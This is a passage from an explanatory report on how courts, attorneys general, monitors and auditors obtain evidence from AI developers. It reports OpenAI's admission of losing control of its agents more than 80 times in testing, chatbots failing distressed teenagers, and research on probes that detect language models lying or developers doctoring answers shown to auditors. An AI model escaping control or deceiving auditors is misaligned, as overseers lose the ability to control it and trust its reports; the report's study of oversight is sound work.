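In the copyright case, OpenAI objected to producing ChatGPT logs on grounds of relevance and privacy. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that the news organisations asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Wang refused because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals, which made conversations without any copied articles relevant too. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He called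 users' privacy interests sincere, but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order protected them enough.

The parents would need the same kind of ruling. If the developer handed over only the 60 failures, the parents could not work out how often the model failed. If it handed over only the short conversations, they would think the model was safe. METR's reviewers depended on OpenAI to fill such gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts, but the parents can ask a judge to order the developer to fill them.

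### Keeping the evidence and answering under oath

A company has to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. According to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, the parties agreed to end that duty in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. Apple, which accuses OpenAI of using former Apple employees to obtain its trade secrets, has also raised concerns about preservation. *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge called those concerns "well-taken" and ordered OpenAI to produce some documents faster.

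Plaintiffs can also question people under oath in depositions. A company must send someone prepared to answer for it on listed topics, and that witness can't avoid a question by saying that another team handles the matter. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes Wang's finding in March that OpenAI's witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared". She also ordered OpenAI to hand over the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. Confidentiality agreements don't generally excuse people from testifying, so a plaintiff with a relevant claim could question the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed about things they can't discuss in public.

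None of this guarantees that a company will comply. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what one of their lawyers called "hiding and destroying evidence". They say an employee's deposition contradicted the company's earlier claims about its ability to search its data. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search. The newspapers had by then been litigating for two and a half years, which a family with one lawyer would find very hard to do.

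### An expert in a locked room

The developer usually hands over sensitive documents after a protective order is in place, which the two sides typically negotiate and the judge signs. The order sorts documents into levels, so the parents might read ordinary confidential papers while only their lawyers and approved experts read the highly confidential ones. Under the Northern District of California's model order for highly sensitive cases, experts inspect source code on a secured computer, in a secured room without internet access. The developer learns who the experts are beforehand and may object, for example because one of them consults for a rival.

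The federal rules let a party test electronic material as well as read it. The parents could ask for the version of the chatbot their son used, even if the developer has since withdrawn it, so that their expert could rerun the 200 long conversations. A judge could even order a company to unlock a model, such as the main one in the Hugging Face attack, though the company would probably object on security grounds.

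Such inspections can go wrong without bad faith. In the copyright case, OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that, after more than 150 hours of searching, OpenAI's engineers had erased much of the experts' work on one machine. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had requested.

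The parents' expert has an advantage over Apollo or Transluce, because the developer can't choose her or edit her conclusions. But she works for one side and can't publish her findings. If she finds that the current chatbot fails in the same way, the order will normally stop her from warning a journalist, and she may need the judge's permission to tell a regulator. Lawyers in related cases have a better chance of obtaining evidence from a lawsuit. In May 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs the testimony that three executives gave in Elon Musk's lawsuit (Weld, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*).

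### When lawyers commission the safety review

Two protections let a developer withhold even relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, though a judge can order disclosure of factual material if the other side badly needs it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere. Neither protection covers the underlying facts. An engineer who told the company's lawyer that the model failed in 60 long conversations doesn't have to reveal what she said to him, but she must answer if the parents' lawyer asks her how often it failed.

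A company might therefore try to make all its safety reviews secret by having lawyers order them. Capital One, an American bank, failed to keep a report secret this way in 2020. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million people, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the bank refused to give the report to customers who sued. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work. It first paid for the investigation as a "business critical" expense, and it shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to produce the report because it had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if nobody had been likely to sue. A district judge upheld the order.

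Companies can still protect a separate legal inquiry from disclosure. After its own breach in 2013, the retailer Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another to inform its lawyers, and in 2015 a judge let it withhold most of the documents from the second.

The Capital One reasoning makes it hard for a developer to withhold tests it ran before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have written frameworks that call for such tests, so they would have run them anyway, and copying a lawyer into the emails does not protect them. In Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California also refused to create a special privilege for a company's routine reviews of its own safety. It is less clear whether a developer can withhold a report written after an incident. OpenAI would struggle to withhold its own technical findings on the Hugging Face attack,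 since it had obvious operational reasons to investigate, but it could withhold its lawyers' opinion on whether Hugging Face could sue.

Litigants may also be able to obtain outside assessors' reports. For example, someone with a relevant claim against Anthropic could ask for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company's research speed-up, but would probably have to read it under a protective order.

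### Improvements made after the harm

Suppose the developer fixes the long-conversation problem a month after the boy's death. The parents would want to tell the jury that the company knew how to fix it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars them from using the fix to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of looking guilty. The rule limits only what the jury hears, so the parents can still get the records of the fix in discovery. Their lawyer can use those records at trial if the developer claims that a fix was impossible, or if a witness testifies that the old version was as safe as possible.

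California's state courts are more generous to plaintiffs. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that California's rule against using later safety improvements to prove fault does not apply to strict liability claims, which allege that a product was defective whether or not the maker was careless. Families in the coordinated San Francisco cases could therefore use later improvements to ChatGPT as evidence of a defect, if the judge accepts that ChatGPT is a product.

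Rule 407 covers only measures taken after an injury. OpenAI strengthened its rules on referring users to the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so Rule 407 limits how the victims can use those changes. British Columbia's complaint says that OpenAI added a "red line" against violence to its guidelines for models in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Rule 407 would not limit the use of that change, because it came two months before the shooting.

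For the parents in the hypothetical case, the rules would work out roughly as follows.

| Record | Can the parents get it? | Can they use it to prove fault in federal court? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from before the release | Yes | Yes |
| A lawyer's memo on the risk of being sued | No, unless the company waives the privilege | No |
| A technical report on the death, ordered by lawyers | Probably, if the company would have needed it anyway | Often, since many courts don't treat an investigation as a repair |
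| The fix made a month later | Yes | No, but they can use it to answer a claim that no fix was possible |
| An outside assessor's unredacted report | Probably, under a protective order | Perhaps, if the assessor testifies |

### What the public gets to see

The public has no general right to documents that the two sides exchange unless someone files them with the court. In the Northern District of California, where many AI cases are filed, a company needs "compelling reasons" to seal a filing that is more than loosely connected to the merits, according to the court's *Order re Motions to Seal*. The parents' lawyers could attach the 60 failed conversations to a motion, and the developer would have to justify keeping them secret.

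Judges there have been fairly strict about AI companies' secrecy requests. When authors sued Meta over its training data, Judge Vince Chhabria called one such request "preposterous" in his *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025). Three months later, in an *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025), he let Meta hide the names of companies it was negotiating with, but not its spending on generative AI or its revenue estimates.

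The Tumbler Ridge cases have tested whether plaintiffs can obtain chat logs. When British Columbia sued in September, Niki Sharma, then the province's Attorney General, said OpenAI had refused its request for the shooter's conversations (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Only the federal police had received them. By the autumn, the plaintiffs were quoting the conversations in redacted complaints, and OpenAI wanted the redacted passages to stay secret.

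On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected nearly all of that request. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. Corley answered that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed redactions of a name and of advice on making weapons. She refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor were a central issue. The rest of the complaints must be on the public record, unredacted, by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones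 de ChatGPT* (2026).

This will show the public what ChatGPT said to the shooter, but the plaintiffs still need to get OpenAI's internal review records in discovery to establish who at the company decided against calling the police.

A trial brings out more evidence. In the spring of 2026 a jury in Oakland heard Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding as a non-profit. Associated Press' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness at $5,000 an hour, still listed many of those risks.

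The most useful safety evidence came from OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. In a deposition played to the court, she said Altman had not told her the truth when he said the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is one witness's account of one model, but no assessor had published anything like it. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May. The case was about a charity's purpose, so the safety decision became public largely by accident, and nobody in the courtroom was responsible for following it up.

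### What an attorney general can demand

State attorneys general can seek evidence from a developer without first suing it. California's Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony during an investigation, and go to court if the company refuses. He needs to show only that the inquiry is within his powers and that the demand is reasonably specific and relevant.

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company seven weeks later. According to his complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking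 risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

OpenAI reported these cases itself. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. But Bonta could ask about all of them, whereas METR and Redwood had to keep to the review period they had agreed with OpenAI. He could also publish the number in a complaint without OpenAI's approval.

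Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Because he has sued, Bonta's lawyers can now also use ordinary discovery, and OpenAI can raise the usual objections. He is asking for an injunction, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The injunction matters more than the penalties, which would come to about $400,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted once. That is a small sum for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways.

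Iowa's Attorney General leads a coalition of 15 that has also sought information about the attack. In October eight states, including Iowa, sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts nine state courts with similar claims, including Florida's, where the state sued in June and has asked for outside oversight of OpenAI's new models. To keep a document from all nine states, OpenAI will have to win the argument for secrecy in each court.

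### Who is allowed to sue at all?

The parents have standing, the right to bring a particular claim, because their son died. Standing is harder to show for people who fear a future disaster, because a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, that an advocacy group can't gain standing by spending money to oppose the defendant.

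On 12 November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups want to block the development of more advanced models, which they say the companies admit they can't control (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). They filed in a California state court under the state's law against unfair business practices (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

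California's rules are only slightly easier to meet. Since 2004 a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend the time preparing the lawsuit. The medical association's staff had spent at least 200 hours on Aetna's policy. The four groups would need to show something similar, such as that staff dropped other projects to help schools or parents deal with rogue agents. General campaigning against AI companies may not be enough. For any public nuisance claim, they also have to show a special injury that the general public doesn't share.

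Bonta faces neither obstacle, because the statute authorises him to sue for the public. If the groups overcome these obstacles, they could ask five developers at once for their internal records on loss of control. The companies would probably fight hardest over standing, because losing on it would expose those records.

### How evidence stays closed

Settlements are the most common way for this evidence to stay secret. Garcia's case against Character.AI settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The protective order normally stays in force after a case ends, and the parents' lawyers would have to return or destroy the confidential documents. A settlement agreement may also forbid the parents to discuss what they learned. Settling is a sensible choice for a family that has already waited three years and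 could still lose, but the next family to sue then starts without the 60 failed conversations. Florida tries to limit this secrecy through its Sunshine in Litigation Act, which bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. California has no equally broad law.

Arbitration limits access to evidence at an earlier stage. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have required users to take disputes to a private arbitrator unless they opt out soon after signing up. An arbitrator usually allows far less discovery than a judge, the hearing is private, and there is no public case file. This is a barrier for an adult who says that ChatGPT gave her psychosis, but a weaker one for the boy's parents, because a minor can generally cancel a contract in California and relatives who sue over a death have usually not agreed to the terms. The victims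 in Tumbler Ridge never accepted OpenAI's terms for the conversations that preceded the shooting, which were the shooter's.

### Outside the United States

Few other countries let a plaintiff demand so much. In Germany a litigant can generally ask the court only for documents she can identify, which doesn't help parents who have never heard of the tests. English courts make each side disclose documents that help or harm its case, but normally don't allow depositions. Canadian rules also require disclosure, and let a plaintiff question the company, usually through one representative.

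OpenAI would rather defend the Tumbler Ridge suits in British Columbia, arguing that many witnesses and records are there, so a court in the province could compel evidence more easily. The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The province seems right about where the most important evidence is, since the disputed decision was OpenAI's. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has already tried to compel evidence from Canada, ordering OpenAI in September to produce documents about its dealings with the shooter. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

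Ontario's Court of Appeal has confirmed that the province's courts can hear a copyright suit by Canadian news companies against OpenAI, even though the developer has no office in Canada, according to Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026).

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to obtain evidence. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Claimants would still need to know roughly what to ask for, and no court has yet applied the directive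 to a chatbot.

Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code also lets someone with a case in a foreign court ask a federal judge to order a person or company in that judge's district to hand over evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the parents in Lyon could ask a federal judge in that city for the 500 test conversations. The judge may refuse, and will consider whether the French court would welcome the help.

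## Can a court order or settlement put an outside monitor in a company?

Yes, American judges have put monitors in companies, including Apple, and many more companies have accepted them in settlements with governments. But no public order or settlement appears to appoint an outsider to monitor a company's AI models. Meta comes closest, because it trains advanced models and is subject to two sets of outside checks. Under federal orders, outside assessors review its privacy programme. Since August 2026, it has also had an obligation to most American states to provide an independent auditor, who will check how Facebook and Instagram treat teenagers but not how Meta's chatbots do.

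### Orders, consent judgments and contracts

A plaintiff who wins can ask the judge for an injunction, which orders the company to do something or stop doing it. The judge may also require an independent monitor to check that the company obeys. The two sides can also agree on terms and ask the judge to sign them as a consent judgment. Breaking either kind of order is contempt of court. Agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) close many cases with consent orders, and a company that breaks one faces fines. A private settlement is only a contract, so a plaintiff who thinks the company has broken it usually has to sue again.

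In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, and appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich as an outside monitor for two years to review its antitrust policies and training. Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests for interviews, and tried to have him removed. An appeals court kept him in place, on the understanding that he would not investigate whether Apple's staff were obeying the law. A monitor at an AI developer with the same limits could check whether staff had learned the safety framework, but not whether anyone had skipped a test.

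The parents in the hypothetical chatbot case might not get even that far. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), the Supreme Court refused to grant an injunction against police chokeholds to a man officers had choked, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. Parents whose son has died face the same problem in federal court. They can win damages, but a judge may say that they have nothing to gain from safer chatbots. State courts don't have to follow Lyons, and a company can agree to a monitor in a settlement. But attorneys general are much better placed to get one, because they sue on behalf of everyone still using the product.

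The details of the clause matter more than the word "monitor", because a developer could truthfully say that an independent reviewer checks its chatbot under either weak or strong terms. Suppose the developer settles with an attorney general and agrees to outside checks. Under weak terms, it hires a consultancy and gives it a written statement that the model refers distressed teenagers to a crisis line. The consultancy tries a sample of short conversations and reports confidentially that the statement is accurate. Under strong terms, a judge chooses the monitor, and the developer pays her fees into an account it doesn't control. She runs 200 long conversations of her own on every new version and reads what staff wrote about the failures. The teenagers' parents can read her report and challenge it at a hearing.

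### How Facebook passed

Facebook's first outside assessors worked on fairly weak terms. The company had settled FTC charges that it misled users about how widely it shared their data. The resulting order, which took effect in August 2012, required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

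PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which the FTC released to the privacy group EPIC under the Freedom of Information Act, covers the two years to 11 February 2017. PwC states that it examined "Management's Assertion", Facebook's own statement about its programme. Accountants normally work this way, but it means the company frames the question. PwC concluded that the privacy controls were effective and that they gave reasonable assurance that Facebook was protecting users' data.

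During those two years Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on millions of its users. Journalists made this public in March 2018, and the FTC then opened an investigation. On 6 June 2019, during the investigation, PwC sent Facebook another report. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC could not complete this assessment, but wrote that it would have found the controls "not operating with sufficient effectiveness". PwC probably examined the controls more closely once the FTC was investigating, though the controls may have changed between the two reports.

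William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been "trying to do it on the cheap". The FTC had approved the assessor and received its reports, but it also missed the problem.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, roughly a month's revenue, and accepted a new order lasting another 20 years. The FTC (2019) listed the changes for assessors:

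- An assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on what management tells it.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- The assessor reports to a new privacy committee of independent directors as well as to the FTC.

Facebook still picks and pays the firm, but the later assessments were more critical. After the first six months, the assessor identified areas to improve, including how independently Facebook's privacy staff could oversee the rest of the company. Meta said in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that it agreed. In May 2023 the FTC proposed stricter terms, citing gaps the assessor had found. One would have stopped Meta from launching any new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta went to court to block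 the proposal. A similar rule would let an AI developer's monitor block releases, which is far more power than METR or Apollo Research has at OpenAI.

An outside reviewer can check only the measures set in the agreement. In 2022 Meta settled a federal case over discrimination in housing advertisements and accepted court oversight until June 2026. It built a system to even out who saw the ads, and an outside firm verified its figures. But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the agreed measure counted how often an ad appeared instead of how many people it reached. Meta could therefore meet its targets without meaningfully improving anyone's access to housing ads.

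### The monitor New Mexico did not get

In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to children. The state then asked Judge Bryan Biedscheid for a Child Safety Monitor, whom the court would appoint and Meta would pay for at least five years (Fortune, 2026). A Meta compliance executive testified that this would only slow down new child safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*).

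Biedscheid rejected the state's proposed monitor in his judgment of 6 August. He had compared Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. According to PPC Land, he thought the monitor would not only measure pollutants but also decide which ones to test for, set the acceptable levels and compel the owner to make a different product. News From The States quotes him as saying at the end of the trial that he was "not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one".

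He objected to the powers the state wanted for the monitor, so a narrower request might have succeeded. For example, a monitor at an AI developer could rerun the developer's own tests and publish the results without deciding how the model should behave.

Biedscheid instead ordered Meta to report on its own compliance every six months for five years. Meta must file the reports in the public court record, and either side can ask for a hearing on them (New Mexico Courts (2026)). The reports cover the judge's ban on romantic or sexualised conversations between Meta's chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. This is one of the few court orders anywhere on chatbot safety. Meta has said it will appeal, and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if it posts a bond.

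### The auditor in the states' settlement

Three weeks later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, just after their trial began in Oakland. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Texas settled separately for over $1 billion. The judge entered the consent judgment on 26 August (PPC Land (2026)).

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor has access to the staff, systems, raw data, internal documents and communications it needs to judge whether Meta is complying, except legally privileged material. It can take concerns directly to the committee. If it finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's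 other recommendations are non-binding.

This is much wider access than PwC's, which started from a management assertion, and wider than OpenAI has given most of its embedded assessors. Swift (2026) notes in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that New Mexico could not get such a provision in its court order. A company facing an expensive trial will sometimes accept terms that a judge would hesitate to impose. The FTC's majority, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), made a similar argument for settling in *In re Facebook, Inc*, writing that the order far exceeded what the agency could expect after years of litigation.

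The weakness is that the states must keep the audit reports confidential, so the public gets only non-confidential summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Tech Policy Press that parents therefore won't be able to decide for themselves whether the platform is safe enough. Parents can't enforce the terms either, because only the participating governments and the courts can, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Individuals and school districts keep their own claims, but a family with a lawsuit would have to fight to get the audit reports in discovery.

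Courts have given outsiders little help in obtaining monitors' reports. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failures over money laundering and accepted a monitor as part of its deal with prosecutors. A customer with a complaint about his mortgage asked to read the monitor's report, and a trial judge agreed to release a redacted version. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2017 because the report was not a judicial document that the public had a right to see. A plaintiff who wants the public to be able to read a monitor's reports should therefore make publication a term of the agreement.

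The settlement lets the auditor set or approve the methods, but what it will measure is still undecided. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* explains why this matters. Internal Meta data from the litigation showed that some of the company's safety tools had been adopted by fewer than 2 per cent of users. Such a tool would pass an audit that checked only whether it existed, but not one that counted how many teenagers it protected.

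The auditor's term is five years, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). JURIST reports that most of Meta's obligations last ten years, so they may go without an outside auditor for half that time. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino he was disappointed that the deal did not ban romantic chatbot conversations with minors.

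| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer works from | Who gets the reports | How long | If the company breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order on Facebook, 2012 | Facebook, with FTC approval | Management's statement about its controls, and tests of them | The FTC; redacted copies on request | 20 years, replaced early | Fines; $5 billion in 2019 |
| FTC order on Facebook, 2019 | Facebook; the FTC can approve or remove | Its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing | The FTC and a board committee | 20 years | Fines |
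| New Mexico judgment, 2026 | Nobody; Meta reports on itself | No outside review | The court, the state and the public | Five years | Contempt of court |
| Settlement with the states, 2026 | Meta and the states' committee together | Staff, systems, raw data and documents | The committee; summaries for the public | Five years | The states can go back to court |

### What people want from OpenAI

Plaintiffs are already asking for a monitor at OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company in San Francisco that August. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor. Their case is in state court, so Lyons is less of an obstacle.

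Florida's request for outside oversight of new models and the injunction that California's Attorney General wants could also lead to a monitor. The four advocacy groups that sued in November instead want work on more advanced models to stop, in which case a monitor would mainly confirm that it had stopped.

A monitor's powers have to fit the wrong the plaintiff proves. The eight states that sued in October mainly object to OpenAI's safety claims, so a judge who agreed with them could reasonably appoint someone to check such claims against test results. That monitor would have no obvious reason to look at experiments with internal agents. Iowa's case might justify broader powers because, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, it includes a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California's law on unfair business practices also helps plaintiffs here. It lets a judge make whatever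 orders are needed to stop a practice, including appointing a receiver to take control of property, which is a much stronger step than appointing a monitor.

OpenAI would probably argue, as Meta did, that a monitor would slow its safety work and that a judge shouldn't design software. The second argument is stronger, though less so against a monitor who only observes and reports.

### A template for the next settlement

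The most detailed proposal for AI cases is *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, from privacy orders to tobacco settlements. Four of the paper's eight authors are from Tech Justice Law, which brings such cases, so it also gives a good idea of what the group's clients are likely to request in cases against OpenAI.

They want the monitor to be a standing body with experts in technology, health, law and other relevant fields, and a clear duty to report to the court or another authority. It could investigate, inspect internal records, interview employees and influence what the company measures. It would also supervise audits by specialists who have no financial reason to certify compliance. These audits would be timed to the company's product cycle. An audit every two years, like PwC's, would miss most releases from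 a developer that puts out a new model every few months.

The company would also have to track specific harms and, for at least 12 months, keep one group of users free of design changes so that researchers could compare them with everyone else. Independent surveys of users would check the company's figures. The proposal fits chatbots imperfectly, because a company that had just fixed a dangerous flaw could hardly leave the old version running for a control group. The paper argues that attorneys general and regulators are better suited than private plaintiffs to run such measurements, which need years of supervision.

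For critics, the most useful settlement term is a public archive of the company's internal documents. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies created one, and a national settlement later that year extended the approach. The papers are now in a library at the University of California, San Francisco, and hundreds of publications have drawn on them. Later settlements with the e-cigarette maker Juul and with opioid companies included similar terms. If the parents' settlement had such a clause, the 60 failed conversations could go into the archive, with personal details removed, instead of back to the developer under the protective order. The next family's lawyers could then cite them in their complaint.

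Chapman and colleagues also want companies to promise not to sue independent researchers, and to pay into a safety research fund that the companies don't control. A developer might accept a monitor more readily than these terms, because a monitor can keep information confidential.

The paper acknowledges the limits of monitoring. In the United States, teams of monitors have overseen police departments for years, usually at the expense of the city or county, with results the paper calls uneven. Corporate governance rules can turn into box-ticking, and companies have an incentive to sideline anyone who gets in the way of the main business. The paper therefore treats a monitor as a supplement to direct bans on harmful designs. In the chatbot case, that would mean forbidding the developer to release a model that goes along with a teenager's suicide plans, and using the monitor to check whether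 the developer complied.

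## Does deeper access make outside reviews better?

It depends on what the reviewer wants to find out. An auditor measuring how often a model gives a certain kind of answer gains a lot from asking it more questions but little from seeing inside it. If she suspects the developer is passing her doctored answers, she can do very little without inside access. When researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it, inside access sometimes helps the auditors and sometimes misleads them.

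Access also does not make an auditor honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors who could walk into factories and take their own samples still filed false pollution readings. In a trial where the factories no longer chose or paid the auditors, and other engineers re-checked the auditors' work, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

### Access against questions and computing power

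Developers and evaluators have argued mostly about how deeply evaluators may look into a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared this depth of access with the queries (inputs sent to the model) and the computing power to analyse the answers that an auditor also needs. They measured depth by layers. A neural network passes each input through a series of hidden layers before it produces an answer. An auditor may see only the answer, the answer and the model's confidence, or both of these and the intermediate calculations in one or more hidden layers.

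Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit question to which the researchers already know the answer, such as whether a particular reply is a lie.
2. Choose a score for how well an auditor answers it.
3. Build a stand-in for the auditor. Goyal and colleagues use a "probe", a small neural network that learns from labelled examples.
4. Decide which amounts of access, queries and computing power to test. A bigger probe stands for more computing power.
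5. Train and score the probe at every combination of the three.
6. Try several designs of probe and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Connect the combinations that score equally well. If many queries with little access score as well as a few queries with deep access, an auditor can swap one for the other.

For two of the three tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

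| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor asks | By how much do the model's average scores for two groups differ? | Does the reported answer really belong to this input, or has the developer swapped in another one? | Did the model lie in this reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
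| More access | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Raises the score by about 0.19 in all, from 0.50 | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |
| More queries | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with a large probe | Help up to about 100 per model | Add 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| More computing power | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Adds at most 0.035 |

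Deeper access mattered least for measuring fairness. If a model gives one group an average score of 0.60 and another 0.45, an auditor can calculate the 0.15 gap from the model's answers alone, and mainly needs enough of them.

Auditors needed deeper access to detect manipulated answers. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, but the developer shows the auditor the model's answer for a very similar applicant who was accepted. An auditor who sees only "accept" has nothing to compare it with, and her score stayed at 0.50 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power she had. Seeing the layer nearest the input helped even after she had seen the others, probably because it keeps traces of the applicant that later layers lose.

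For lies, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. A developer that refuses to show an evaluator its model's internals could therefore make up much of the loss by handing over thousands more transcripts. How much it could make up depends on the model, since full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

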